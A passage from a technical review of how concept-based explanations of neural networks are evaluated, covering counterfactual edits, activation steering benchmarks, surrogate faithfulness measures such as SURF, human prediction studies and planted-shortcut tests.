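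Step 3 makes LIBERTy's effects different from those in the ambulance example. If education influences work experience in the graph, changing a candidate's education also changes the experience on the CV. A model that reads only the experience would then show an effect of education. This effect correctly describes what would happen if the candidate had studied longer, but an auditor who wants to know which lines of the CV the model uses would regard it as a false positive and would have to hold experience fixed to avoid it.

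The texts are also synthetic, so Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold. Even with the random terms fixed, the language model may change more than the relevant sentences, because changing a concept in its instructions could also affect how it phrases the rest.

Researchers have also started to use edits to check the explanations that models write themselves. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes an audit called EDCT, which edits an image to test a vision-language model's explanation of its own answer.

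### Concepts with many values

A cross sign is either present or absent, but the concept "vehicle" covers ambulances, trams, canoes and much else. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, test whether a method can find where a language model represents such a concept. They intervene on the model's activations rather than its input. A good representation should be complete, meaning that it covers every kind of vehicle, and exclusive, meaning that it contains nothing unrelated to vehicles. (This is unrelated to the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues.)

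The benchmark has six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. For each value of a concept, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in that value, such as one about the Great Pyramid of Giza ending in "Egypt". Appapogu and colleagues recorded the activations just before the last word, and each method used them to find a region of activation space for the concept. The simplest region is a single direction, as in a CAV. Most of the methods return an affine subspace, the set of points Lq + b, where b is the average activation for the concept, the columns of L are a few directions, and q sets how far to move along each.

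To test a region, they draw a random point s from it and mix it into the model's current activation h while the model responds to an unrelated prompt:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs,

where α is the strength of the intervention. If s comes from a good region for vehicles, the response should mention a vehicle, and many such points should yield many kinds of vehicle. A second language model grades each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, which is the measure of exclusivity, and also for fluency and for following the prompt. Completeness is a diversity score, also from 0 to 2, which rises as the responses spread more evenly over individual values (tram, canoe) and categories (rail, water). The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four, so one very low score pulls it down sharply.

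The table shows the overall scores, averaged over the concepts, for four language models and some of the methods.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine subspace from differences between values | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Affine subspace from factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
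| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Single direction from a difference in means | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Random points around the average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The mixture and the sparse autoencoder learn their regions or directions from general text, and the experimenter then picks those that respond to the concept. The affine subspaces beat single directions on every model. Much of their advantage came from their centre, b, since they did much worse when centred on zero. Even random steps away from b worked fairly well on the smallest model, but they failed on the others, so the directions in L matter too.

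Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept in its answer, had the highest average score on the three larger models. For days of the week, a curve fitted through the seven days scored higher than prompting on Gemma-3-27B (1.93 versus 1.87), but prompting scored higher on Llama and Qwen. These results are a good reason to use prompts to control a model, but they matter less for evaluating explanations, because a prompt doesn't show where the model represents a concept such as vehicles.

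Despite its name, the exclusivity score measures only whether a response mentions the concept appropriately, so a response that mentioned a tram along with three irrelevant countries could still get the top score. A high score also shows only that activations from the region can make a model write about vehicles, not that the model uses the same region when it decides, for example, whether a text describes an ambulance. Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one layer per model and that the grading model doesn't always agree with people.

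### Changing two concepts at once

The causal concept effect measures what happens when a single concept changes, so it can't show how concepts combine, which a multi-concept explanation also describes. For example, four classifiers might detect ambulances using only the cross sign and the flashing light. The first outputs 1, meaning ambulance, if both are present, the second if at least one is, and the third if exactly one is. The fourth adds 0.5 for each one present.

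| Classifier | Both | Cross only | Light only | Neither | Average effect of cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross AND light | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| cross OR light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| cross XOR light | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column is the causal concept effect of the cross when half the photographs contain a light. It is the same for three of the four classifiers. It is zero for the exclusive-or, even though adding or removing a cross always changes that classifier's output, because adding a cross raises the output in photographs without a light and lowers it in photographs with a light, so the changes average to zero.

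The effect also depends on which photographs the auditor uses. If 90% of them contain a flashing light, the effect of the cross is 0.9 for the AND classifier and 0.1 for the OR classifier. Goyal and colleagues account for this by defining the effect relative to the process that produces the images. Two auditors who use different photographs can therefore correctly measure different effects in the same network.

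To find out how the concepts combine, the auditor needs all four versions of each photograph. She can then compute the interaction,

f(both) − f(cross only) − f(light only) + f(neither),

which is the effect of the cross when there is a light minus its effect when there isn't. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR, −2 for the exclusive-or and 0 for the classifier that adds. This separates AND from OR, which get identical ConceptSHAP scores.

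Removing one part at a time is especially misleading when a network has redundant evidence. In a photograph with both a cross and a light, removing either one leaves the OR classifier's output at 1, so both would appear irrelevant. FunnyBirds probably contains many cases like this. Hiding the tail loses the most information because it has the most variants, but with 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, only about one species in seven would share its other four parts with another species. A network that used all the evidence could therefore identify most birds with any single part missing. Its score for the species might still fall a little, but if it fell by less than 5%, an explanation that highlighted the missing part would lose points.

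Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. Their completeness tests remove several parts at once, but check only whether the prediction changes, not how the parts combine. The researchers argue that it isn't yet sensible to evaluate anything beyond individual concepts, since most explanation methods rate each feature on its own. That is a reasonable defence for saliency maps, but SECA was already producing explanations containing AND and NOT two years earlier.

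### Edits that change more than one concept

An intervention can mislead if the edit changes more than the intended concept. If someone paints over the cross on an ambulance and leaves a smudge, the network may be reacting to the smudge. FunnyBirds solved this problem by training on incomplete birds, but an auditor who has to examine a finished network can't do the same, because retraining it on edited photographs would produce a different network. Interventions on activations have a similar problem. Abraham and colleagues warn that, without careful control, these interventions can put a network into states that no real input would produce.

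Goyal and colleagues point out that their definition may fail for mutually exclusive concepts, which can't be changed independently. Adding snow to a photograph of a sunny beach, for example, means removing some of the sand. They also give the example of testing whether a "doctor" classifier depends on the doctor being male. The ideal edit would replace each man with a woman who has the same clothes and posture, which is very hard to do by hand.

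Goyal and colleagues tried to automate such edits with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images with or without a given concept. When it generated both images of a pair from scratch, the estimated effects were close to the exact ones (0.59 compared with 0.58 for the most biased bars, and 0.65 compared with 0.69 for the most biased scenes). When it edited existing images, the estimates were only about half the exact effects (0.30 and 0.35). No exact effects were available for a third test on photographs of faces, so they compared their estimates with those from another image generator's edits. The results were similar, but both generators could have the same flaw.

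The generator's most likely flaw is that it reproduces the correlation the intervention is meant to remove. A generator that learns from photographs in which bicycles and cars appear together may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle, and the measured effect of bicycles would then include the effect of cars. Goyal and colleagues propose checking that the measured effect is large for the class label itself and almost zero for a meaningless mark added at random. Their generator passed both checks on the coloured digits. These checks catch gross failures but wouldn't reveal that a generator adds cars along with bicycles, though looking through a sample of its pictures might.

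### The cost of combinations

The number of versions of an input doubles with each yes-or-no concept. Five removable parts give 32 versions of a bird, so testing every combination on the 500 test images would take 16,000 renderings, which is feasible. In CEBaB, each aspect has three values, so four aspects give 81 versions of every review, or about 186,000 texts in total, but Abraham and colleagues paid for fewer than 13,000 edits. One of Balayn and colleagues' tasks had 78 concepts, so changing every pair in each of 300 photographs would take about 900,000 edits, not counting combinations of three or more.

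Interventions are therefore a poor way to search for unknown rules in photographs, but they can test a rule someone has already proposed. If SECA returned "cross sign AND flashing light" for the ambulance classifier, the auditor could take 100 photographs, make the four versions of each (400 pictures, including the originals), and check whether the score is high only when both the cross and the light are present. If the score was just as high with the cross alone, the AND would be wrong. The test wouldn't show whether the network also relies on something SECA never listed.

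## Judging explanations without ground truth

Testing SECA's rule on ordinary photographs can show that it leaves something out, without the need to plant a bias, generate a dataset or edit a picture. If the ambulance classifier relied only on "cross sign AND flashing light", anyone could use the rule to predict its output for every new photograph. If those predictions are right for only 85 photographs out of 100, the rule is wrong or incomplete.

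This is why many researchers prefer to evaluate explanations on the models people already use. A hospital needs an explanation of the cancer detector it has bought, not of a copy retrained on stamped X-rays. An auditor can run the detector on any number of images and check the explanation's predictions against its outputs. This tests the whole explanation rather than just one planted item, because a failed prediction can reveal any omission that affects the output on the test images.

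However, correlated concepts can make a false explanation predict well. In the ConExp example, where the cross mattered far more than the sky, the rule "blue sky means ambulance" would still correctly predict the classifier's output for 80 of the 100 photographs.

### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja apply this idea to methods that discover their own concepts, such as ACE. They use a surrogate, which is a function that turns an explanation into an output. An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate's output equals the network's for every input, and otherwise its error is

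error = average of d(φ(x), s(E(x))),

where φ is the network, E(x) is the explanation of image x, s is the surrogate and d is a distance. For SECA's rule, the surrogate would simply check for a cross and a light. For a list of concept vectors with importances, it is less obvious how to get from the list to an output.

Many researchers work around the lack of ground truth by deleting concepts in order of importance and recording how far the network's accuracy falls. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Researchers have painted pixels grey, filled them in from their surroundings, or set a concept's value to zero inside the network, and any of these may leave part of the concept behind or disturb another one. Deletion may also produce an input unlike any real one. In earlier work that Kumar and Ahuja cite, researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic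 inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features.

Two earlier measures do use surrogates. ICE, a successor to ACE, rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and passes them through the rest of the network. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues does the same using an extra trained network. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be no more complicated than the reasoning a reader could do with the explanation, and these surrogates are far more complicated. Both measures also ignore the importances, so an explanation could list completely wrong ones and still get the same score, and they measure errors only on the predicted or correct class.

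The alternative that Kumar and Ahuja propose, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies each concept's value by its importance and adds up the results:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ,

where cᵢₖ is the value of concept k for class i and αᵢₖ is its importance. If "cross" has a value of 2 and an importance of 3, and "light" has a value of 1 and an importance of 2, the surrogate's ambulance score is 8. The network's last layer works in much the same way, because it computes each class score as a weighted sum of activations plus a constant.

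SURF then compares the surrogate with the network in two ways. The score error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all images and classes. For the probability error, SURF converts both sets of scores to probabilities and averages ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ| over the images. If the network gives "ambulance" 90% and "van" 10%, and the surrogate gives them 60% and 40%, the probability error is 0.3.

A weighted sum suits explanations that are themselves weighted sums, but not logical rules. No choice of importances for "cross" and "light" can give 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. SURF could score an AND only if the explanation listed the combination as a concept of its own. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, make the opposite choice and use a surrogate built from many decision trees, which can represent interactions but which no reader could work through by hand. (Theirs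 predicts how the detection of a concept changes when parts of a retinal image change.)

### Testing SURF and the leading methods

Kumar and Ahuja tested their measure on three explanations of a network that recognises 101 kinds of object. The first copies the network's last layer. It has one concept per class, with the same direction as the class's weight vector and an importance equal to the vector's length. The second keeps these directions but has random importances, and the third has random directions and importances. A sound measure should give the first explanation no error and the third the most.

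| Measure (probability error) | Copied from network | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's surrogate | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Completeness surrogate | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF ranks the three correctly. The completeness surrogate's result is bizarre, but the test may be unfair to it. Yeh and colleagues designed the surrogate for a set of concepts that all classes share, and this test used it to rebuild thousands of activations from a single number for each class.

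SURF also has limitations. Its probability error is almost the same when only the importances are random as when everything is random, even though the surrogate picked the network's top class for 97.5% of images in the first case and 1.3% in the second. The copied explanation gets a perfect score but may tell a reader little, since its only concept for "ambulance" might as well be called "ambulance". Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with an assessment of how understandable the concepts are.

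They then scored seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

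In the main comparison, the sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, had the lowest errors. MCD and HU-MCD, which represent a concept by several directions instead of one, came next. The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other object-recognition networks, but on one of them its surrogate matched the top class for only 62% of images. For a network that estimates age from a face, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO's.

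Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, but this depends on the threshold for faithfulness, which they don't give. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 41 measures, found that few come with a clear standard for a good score. The comparison also puts ICE at a disadvantage because its importances are TCAV scores, which were not meant to be weights in a sum. But readers who see these scores listed as importances may well treat them as weights, so the low score is a fair warning against doing so.

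The choice of measure can change which method appears more faithful. HU-MCD's developers used a deletion test to argue that it was more faithful than MCD. HU-MCD also scores better on SURF when the methods find only a few concepts, but MCD scores better when they find many. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) by Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, chose concepts to maximise faithfulness, which reduced the error by at least 30% compared with the best previous method. The method was built to do well on this measure, so an independent one would be a better test.

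### Human labels as the answer key

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) compares explanations with what people see in the pictures. It uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has about 11,800 photographs of 200 species, labeled with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as "white throat", and the positions of 12 body parts.

They tested a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. Its builders take a trained network, find a CAV for each attribute, and use the CAVs to reduce every image to 112 numbers, one per attribute. A new linear layer predicts the species from these numbers alone. An attribute's contribution to a prediction is its number multiplied by its weight for that species.

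The first measure, concept global importance, is the cosine similarity between an attribute's 200 weights, one per species, and the human labels. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and Aysel and colleagues expect a meaningful explanation to score close to 1. The actual scores varied widely, and "black eye" scored −0.63.

The concept existence measure is the share of the most important attributes that people marked as present in the image. The most important attribute was present in 49% of all test images and in 55% of correctly classified ones. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important attribute was "white throat".

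For the concept location measure, Aysel and colleagues draw a heatmap for each attribute and check whether its brightest region contains the centre of the correct body part. The region contained the centre for 13% of the top attributes when it covered a twelfth of the image, and for 59% when it covered half. A randomly chosen region would succeed about 8% and 50% of the time if body parts were equally likely to be anywhere, so the heatmaps were only slightly better than chance.

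These results are good evidence that the attribute names are unreliable. If the direction called "white throat" responds strongly to a bird with a black throat, the name is misleading, whatever the model uses the direction for. But the existence measure can also penalise a correct explanation. Aysel and colleagues rank attributes by the size of their contribution, and a negative attribute value multiplied by a negative weight makes a positive contribution. "White throat" could therefore rank first because its absence is evidence for a redstart. An explanation containing "NOT blue sky" would lose points in the same way.

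A more basic problem arises when a model relies on something nobody labelled. Suppose people have labelled the crosses, lights and stripes on ambulances, but the classifier relies on the sky. An explanation that names the cross and highlights the right spot gets perfect scores for existence and location, although it is unfaithful to the model. A correct explanation would name the sky, which has no label to match. Using human labels as ground truth assumes that the model relies on the same features as people, and an auditor searching for shortcuts can't assume that. Aysel and colleagues describe their measures as sanity checks on whether concepts are correctly identified in the images, and the measures work for that purpose.

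### Asking people to predict the model

SURF uses a weighted sum in place of the reasoning of a person reading the explanation. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) instead recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to learn to predict an image classifier's output.

Each participant went through three rounds. In each round they studied five images with the classifier's outputs and, in most conditions, saliency maps, and then predicted its output for seven new images. The maps were hidden during the test because participants could have used them to infer the answer without learning how the classifier works. Each task had eight conditions, with about 30 people per condition. Six conditions each used a different saliency method, one had no maps, and one was a control whose maps showed what is visually conspicuous in the image,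 independent of the classifier.

The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. In the first and third tasks, the classifier got half the images wrong, so people could not predict its output just by recognizing the animal.

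The table shows utility combined over the three rounds. Utility is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
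| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With the huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of outputs correctly in the last round, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show where to look but not what matters there. If the maps highlight the ears for both kinds of fox, a reader still doesn't know which property of the ears the classifier uses. Colin and colleagues also found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

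Concept-based explanations could in principle supply the missing "what", but this experiment didn't include them, and Colin and colleagues cite a study on synthetic images in which they didn't help either. People's predictions of the output also don't reveal which rule they have learned. A person who believes the rule is "snow" and one who believes it is "snow AND NOT grass" will give the same answers unless some test images show both snow and grass.

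The study also compared utility with a deletion-based faithfulness score and found no positive relationship. Colin and colleagues consider this alarming because such scores guide much of the field. But the deletion score itself may be at fault, as Kumar and Ahuja's criticism suggests. In that case, truly faithful explanations might still be more useful.

Prediction studies with human participants are expensive to repeat for every new method, so *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with a large language model, which sees examples of a classifier's outputs and then predicts new ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that such simulators can bypass the explanations. A language model that can guess the classifier's output from the input alone may score well however bad the explanation is. ConSim's baselines without explanations help detect this, but they can't show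 whether the simulator used an explanation as a person would.

### Checking the measures themselves

When a deletion test prefers HU-MCD and SURF prefers MCD, someone has to decide which measure to believe. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) calls this meta-evaluation, the evaluation of the evaluation method. One way to do it comes from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), which defines a measure's diagnosticity as

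D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v),

the probability that measure F picks the more faithful of two explanations. To calculate it, a researcher has to know which explanation is more faithful without using F. Evaluation without ground truth therefore seems to need ground truth after all, at least to validate the measure.

Measures of explanation quality often fail when the correct explanation is known, which is a serious reason to doubt them when it isn't. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested existing measures on correct explanations of decision trees, whose rules anyone can read. The explanations should have received perfect scores, but every measure rated them far lower. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), many common measures for descriptions of single neurons failed one of two basic checks, which involve missing labels and extra labels.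 Recall on its own failed because it counts only the inputs that strongly activate the neuron, so it can't penalise a description for being too broad. For a neuron that responds only to ambulances, "vehicle" would score as well as "ambulance".

Defenders of evaluation on ordinary models can reply that the cases with known answers are often unlike the models people want explained. A measure that fails on a decision tree might do better on a neural network. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the setting can matter. They have a language model describe a concept inside a vision network, then score the description by how well it predicts which new images activate the concept. On computer-generated faces with known attributes, the correct descriptions scored 88.2% and the generated ones 85.2%. They take this as validation of the score.

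The best way to produce descriptions depended on the images. Showing the language model only images that strongly activated the concept improved the descriptions for generated faces but made them worse for tissue slides and satellite photographs. In those two datasets, the images with the strongest activations were often outliers, such as empty slides for a concept meaning "pale staining". Tuning the procedure on faces would therefore have led to the wrong settings for the slides. The score itself may still work on real images, but testing it on generated faces can't establish that.

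Kumar and Ahuja's copied explanation partly addresses the concerns of both sides, because it is a known answer taken from an ordinary network. Such an answer is available only because the last layer is simple enough to read, and SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers. Their check also compares a perfect explanation with random ones, whereas an auditor usually has to choose between two that are partly right.

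Planted biases could provide such cases. For the network trained on coloured dates and times, a good measure should score an explanation that lists "yellow AND minute" higher than one that lists "shirt". The photographs and the network are fairly ordinary, and the experimenter knows part of the answer, provided the network learned the planted rule.

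## Did the model learn what was planted, and only that?

A planted bias provides a reference answer only if the network has learned it. Balayn and colleagues relied on high training accuracy to confirm this, but a network can reach the same accuracy without learning the bias. If every ambulance in the training set has a yellow sticker and no van does, a network that uses only the flashing lights may also classify every training photograph correctly. A network that has memorised the photographs may do so too, since large networks can fit even random labels. High accuracy on new photographs rules out memorising, but if the new ambulances have both the sticker and the lights, it doesn't show which the network uses.

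This problem has already affected published work. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* treated the background as the correct explanation for its bird-and-dog classifier because the network could classify images from the background alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was also highly accurate when shown only the animals. A saliency map that highlighted the dog would have counted as an error, even though the dog was enough for the network to classify the image correctly.

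### Removing the concept or moving it

The simplest improvement is to test the network on images without the planted concept. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes such a test with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Planting a dot whose colour indicated the class lowered accuracy on clean test images from 75% to 28.5%. The network had clearly come to depend on the dot, but it had also learned something from the photographs, because guessing would give only 10%.

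Removing part of an image can mislead if the result is unlike any picture in the training set. Yang and Kim's networks performed no better than chance when only the supposedly irrelevant part of an image remained. Zhou and colleagues object that the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar, not because they normally ignore that part. Cutting something out can also leave information behind, as when a dog-shaped hole in a bamboo forest still shows the dog's outline.

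Moving the concept to the wrong class is more informative. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes such a test with chest X-rays. Each of five medical labels had its own symbol. In training, 90% of the images carried symbols, which matched the labels nine times out of ten. The researchers made two test sets for each label, one with its symbol on all the positive images and one with its symbol on all the negative images. A network that relies on the symbols should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second. The other 10% of the training images had no symbols, so the researchers could also test the network on unmarked X-rays without using a kind of image that was absent from training.

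When there are two classes, swapping the planted feature between them can show whether a network relies on it or is merely confused by the edits. Suppose an experimenter takes the stickers off the ambulances and pastes them onto the vans. A network that relies on the sticker should then get nearly all the photographs wrong, while one that is merely confused should get about half of them right by chance. Accuracy far below 50% is therefore hard to explain unless the network relies on the sticker.

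A network trained without the planted bias is a useful control. In another test in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, a network trained on ImageNet photographs with a planted watermark got 52.4% of clean test images right, while a network trained without the watermark got 78.9%, so difficult photographs alone don't explain the lower score. A control can also reveal problems with the edits. If pasting a sticker onto a van changes the output of a network that never saw stickers in training, the sticker may be covering something important.

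Soilis's network trained on unstamped photographs was also a control, and it was far less accurate than the networks trained with stamps. But it shows only how much one network learned without stamps. If a larger network could have reached 95% accuracy without them, the gap would be much weaker evidence.

### Changing the labels

Zhou and colleagues replace this estimate with a ceiling that applies to every network. Before planting anything, they change some of the labels at random. With two classes, each label stays the same with probability r and switches with probability 1 − r. A network that ignores the planted concept then has an expected accuracy on new images of at most

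p* = max(r, 1 − r).

(If r is below 0.5, a network that doesn't use the concept does best by recognising the original class and giving the opposite answer.) They then plant the concept according to the new labels, so a network that uses it can exceed the accuracy ceiling.

Suppose r is 0.7 and 300 of 1,000 test photographs have had their labels switched. The experimenter pastes a sticker onto every photograph now labelled "ambulance", whatever vehicle it shows. A network that recognises vehicles perfectly and ignores stickers gets 700 right. If another network gets 950 right, at least 250 of those photographs have switched labels that don't match the vehicle shown, so the network must have used the stickers.

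A network could also beat the ceiling by luck, particularly on a small test set. For N test photographs, the chance that a network gets at least n right without using the planted concept is no more than

Σ C(N, k) (p*)ᵏ (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs from N. With r = 0.7 and 20 photographs, such a network could get 16 or more right about 24% of the time. With 200 photographs, it would get 160 or more right only about once in 1,000 tries.

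When r is 1, no labels change and the ceiling is 100%, so the test is uninformative. Zhou and colleagues set r to 0.5 in their main experiment with birds, which makes the labels random and the ceiling 50%. Only 70 of their 100 networks exceeded 95% test accuracy, and the researchers evaluated saliency maps only for those. The other 30 did not learn the artefact well enough even though nothing else predicted the label, so experimenters cannot assume that a network has learned an artefact just because they planted it.

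The ceiling also makes it possible to test explanations during training. As a network's accuracy rises further above 50%, it must be using the artefact more, so the artefact's share of the credit should rise too. Only SHAP showed this rise consistently, and only for watermarks. The maps also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which is a problem for any method that uses them to find rules containing NOT. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the absence of a watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat credit as correct anywhere that an artefact could have appeared.

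The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The network trained on them was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. It also gave each word an attention weight, which some researchers treat as a measure of the word's importance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the weight. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% on average. Someone who relied on the weights would probably not have noticed that the articles mattered.

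Changing the labels would also have strengthened the tests of combinations. If Balayn and colleagues had assigned "male" and "female" at random before adding the coloured dates and times of D4, an accuracy of 99% would have proved that the network used the stamps. Since colour alone doesn't predict the label in D4, that accuracy would also have proved that the network combined colour with something else. The other cue could have been the length of the text rather than the time, because a stamp with a time is longer than one without.

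### Redundant concepts

The time and the length of the stamp are redundant, because a network can do equally well with either. The same redundancy arises when an experimenter deliberately links two concepts to one class. If every ambulance has a sticker and a blue sky, a network might use the sticker, the sky or both, and its accuracy on similar photographs doesn't show which.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied which concepts networks prefer when several predict the label equally well. They used images of simple objects that vary in colour, size, shape and orientation. The training images might be small red squares for label 1, medium green ellipses for label 2 and large blue triangles for label 3. After training, the researchers tested the networks on combinations that were not in the training images. For a small blue ellipse, a network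 should output 1 if it uses size, 2 if it uses shape and 3 if it uses colour.

Three quite different kinds of network relied mainly on colour. Their outputs matched the colour of the new combinations nearly 100% of the time. For two of the three, the outputs matched each of the other concepts only a third of the time, as expected from a network that uses colour alone. The third, a ResNet, also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. Each network's reliance on the concepts varied little over ten training runs. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the set of predictive concepts, the networks relied mainly on size instead.

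They explain the preference by simplicity. Far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule. To estimate how complicated each concept is, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise its labels. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the order of preference, although four concepts are a small sample for testing a theory.

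If an experimenter plants a colour and a shape that predict the label equally well, the network will probably use the colour and may ignore the shape. If it does ignore the shape, a faithful explanation would leave the shape out, and it would be a mistake to score that omission as a miss.

Networks sometimes use more than one concept. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car has a background (such as an alley or a forest road) and an object beside it (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. A standard network was 97.6% accurate on data like this. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was of the wrong type, by 11.2 points when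 only the object was, and by 69.2 points when both were, to 28.4%, well below chance.

This result may differ from Scimeca and colleagues' partly because their concepts predicted the label perfectly, so a network that had learned colour gained nothing from learning size. In UrbanCars, each planted concept is wrong 5% of the time, and a network can do better by combining them. The network's reliance on each concept also changes during training. After one pass through the training data, the outputs of Li and colleagues' network matched the background in 82.6% of a balanced set of images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Any check on reliance should therefore use the finished network. *MiMu* (2025) reports that planting a strong shortcut together with a weak one often gave results between those for each shortcut alone, possibly because the network relied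 less on the strong one. It describes the effect of such interactions as unknown.

The UrbanCars figures may look like evidence of a complicated interaction, because the two separate losses add up to only 26.5 points. But a network that simply adds up its evidence could produce the same pattern. Suppose an ambulance classifier gives the vehicle itself a weight of 1, the sticker 1 and the sky 1.5. Each weight counts as positive if the concept suggests "ambulance" and negative if it suggests "van", and the output is "ambulance" when the total is above zero. For a photograph of an ambulance:

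| What suggests "van" | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.5 | ambulance |
| sticker | 1.5 | ambulance |
| sky | 0.5 | ambulance |
| sticker and sky | −1.5 | van |

Both the sticker and the sky affect the total. Changing the sticker lowers it by 2, changing the sky lowers it by 3, and changing both lowers it by exactly 5. Changing only one never changes the output, so a test that changes one concept at a time and counts changed outputs would miss both effects.

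*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a model of this kind to analyse networks with several shortcuts, and tests it on real networks. In one experiment, a network had to tell cats from dogs in images with eight planted shortcuts. The other shortcuts outweighed any one that was changed, so a test that counted changed outputs found no shortcuts in three of five training runs. A test that measured the change in the scores behind the output found all eight. The scores should be taken before the network converts them to probabilities, because a fall in score from 9 to 7 would lower a probability only from 99.99% to 99.91%. With four shortcuts, the effects of changing each one separately predicted the accuracy for every combination almost perfectly, so these networks do seem to have added up the evidence. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi used generative AI tools to help draft the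 proofs and run the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

The additive model also casts doubt on a common way of measuring reliance. When Li and colleagues balanced the training data so that the background no longer predicted the type of car, the accuracy lost to a mismatched object grew from 11.3 to 36.4 points. They conclude that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. Alavi shows that accuracy can fall this way even if reliance on the other shortcut stays the same. If the ambulance classifier stopped using the sticker, a sky associated with vans would bring its total to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and it would give the wrong answer. The sky's weight would still be 1.5, but the sticker would no longer offset it.

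Both effects may be present in UrbanCars, and the accuracy figures can't separate them. Using a fall in accuracy as the reference answer, as Yang and Kim did, therefore risks misjudging a network that has other shortcuts available. Measuring the change in scores avoids at least this problem.

### An unexpected concept may be an error or a discovery

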